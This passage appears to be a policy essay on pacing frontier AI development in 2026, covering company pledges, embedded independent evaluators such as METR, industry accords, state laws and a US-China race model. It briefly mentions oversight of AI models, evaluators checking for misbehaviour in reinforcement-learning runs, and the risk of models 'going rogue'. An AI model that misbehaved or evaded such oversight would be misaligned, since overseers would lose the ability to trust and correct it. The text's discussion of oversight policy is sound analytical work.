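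Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits under the law Amodei wants would total 12 to 18 months.

### Promises and what came of them

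In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model can be only as safe as its lead allows.

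By September Anthropic was ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race commercially and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, and argued that the industry should not police itself. In the race model, the leader is the one with room to be careful. Amodei may therefore have been sincere, but there is reason to doubt that Anthropic would stay careful if it lost its lead.

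The promise on evaluators spread quickly at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns.

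On 29 September, Meta nevertheless joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies said they would monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company can sign the accord without accepting the close access that Amodei and Altman had promised.

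In October Anthropic gave inside access to six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

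OpenAI's agreements came on 16 November and were narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of four capable outside groups but did not think the terms met Altman's pledge. Apollo Research would send six people for four months, and Transluce would have six weeks. METR had proposed a broader survey but would instead examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (a kind of training by reward). The evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four assessments covered whether the company follows its own safety rules.

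| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | METR is inside, with broad access and the right to publish |
| OpenAI will match that access | Four outside groups have agreed to short, narrower assessments |
| Accord signatories will work with an independent evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI have named theirs, but the terms differ widely |
| Anthropic will wait before using a new model to build the next | The 14-day rule is only days old |

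Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may treat these agreements as a first step, which would make the difference less serious. But the difference also shows how a good practice can weaken as it spreads. In the invented example, a company that offers full access loses 0.3 points and gains 0.35. If recruits and customers can't tell full access from a limited pilot, a company that offers the pilot also gains 0.35 but loses only 0.1. Its net gain is then 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the more open company. A common standard for access would let the more open company gain more than its imitators.

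Even Anthropic's arrangement may fall short of what Amodei promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says neither company is giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have valuable secrets to protect. Security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because they will spend much of their time reading its internal documents. Other researchers told NPR that tests often cannot predict how a model will behave outside the test settings.

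Evaluators also have their own incentives. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a company should be its embedded evaluator.

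A company's employees must also be free to talk to the evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

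The information evaluators publish can also affect the race. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capability can lead rivals to act less safely. Rivals who want to commit to safety together need to know instead whether the others are keeping their word.

### Whether safety pays

There is some evidence that companies benefit from being careful. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices. He is describing his own company's strategy, though, and Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise a practice to fit in. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Global Security Mag that AI models going rogue are a business risk, so oversight helps keep a developer in business.

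On 30 November Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares were about 8% higher in early trading that day, but the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of safety. The shares had fallen below their original price the week before, and Tech Trenches points out that funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a major stock index.

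The delay is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also released new versions of two of its main models ten days before its shares began trading. An embedded evaluator could check the dates, but Anthropic would still decide when its safety work was good enough to resume.

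Anthropic might be winning partly because customers trust it, or it might be able to be cautious because it is winning for other reasons. The evidence so far fits either view. A better test would be whether a careful company keeps its evaluators and waiting periods when it falls behind and loses customers. If it does, its commitments are stronger than the one Anthropic dropped in February.

A law could make that test unnecessary by imposing the same burdens on every developer. Amodei wants legislation that requires the waiting period, risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Donald Trump has instead praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Illinois has gone further than the federal government with an audit law for frontier AI (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). A state can influence developers beyond its borders if they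 would rather meet its rules than lose its customers, much as tanker owners installed equipment to keep their access to ports.

Developers can comply with a law without changing much. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law but treats another as the real one. Laws can also protect the companies they regulate. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker that only large developers can afford the lawyers that Amodei's rules would require. He fears they would write the rules and then shut everyone else out. If so, the rules would be an outsider penalty that protects members without making the public safer.

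### The race with China

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a newer model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to this problem. The model has four possible situations. In the first, both sides prefer to pause regardless of what the other does. In the second, both race. In the third, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, as in a stag hunt. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the other side races to catch up.

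The article argues that Amodei's plan assumes the last of these, because he wants to slow American developers while limiting China's access to advanced chips. In the model, however, the side that is behind stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, and having fewer chips does not have this effect. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents might therefore do more than export controls to bring about a joint pause, although controls could still give the leader more time.

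The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could spread evidence of such incidents, but it wouldn't reduce what either country would gain by winning the race. The first reactions to a slower pace were also negative. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

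Any agreement on speed would also be much harder to check than one on missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because, unlike tests in the atmosphere, nobody could detect them from a distance. Inspectors inside the data centres could tell what the machines were doing, but each country would have to let the other's inspectors near its most valuable secrets.
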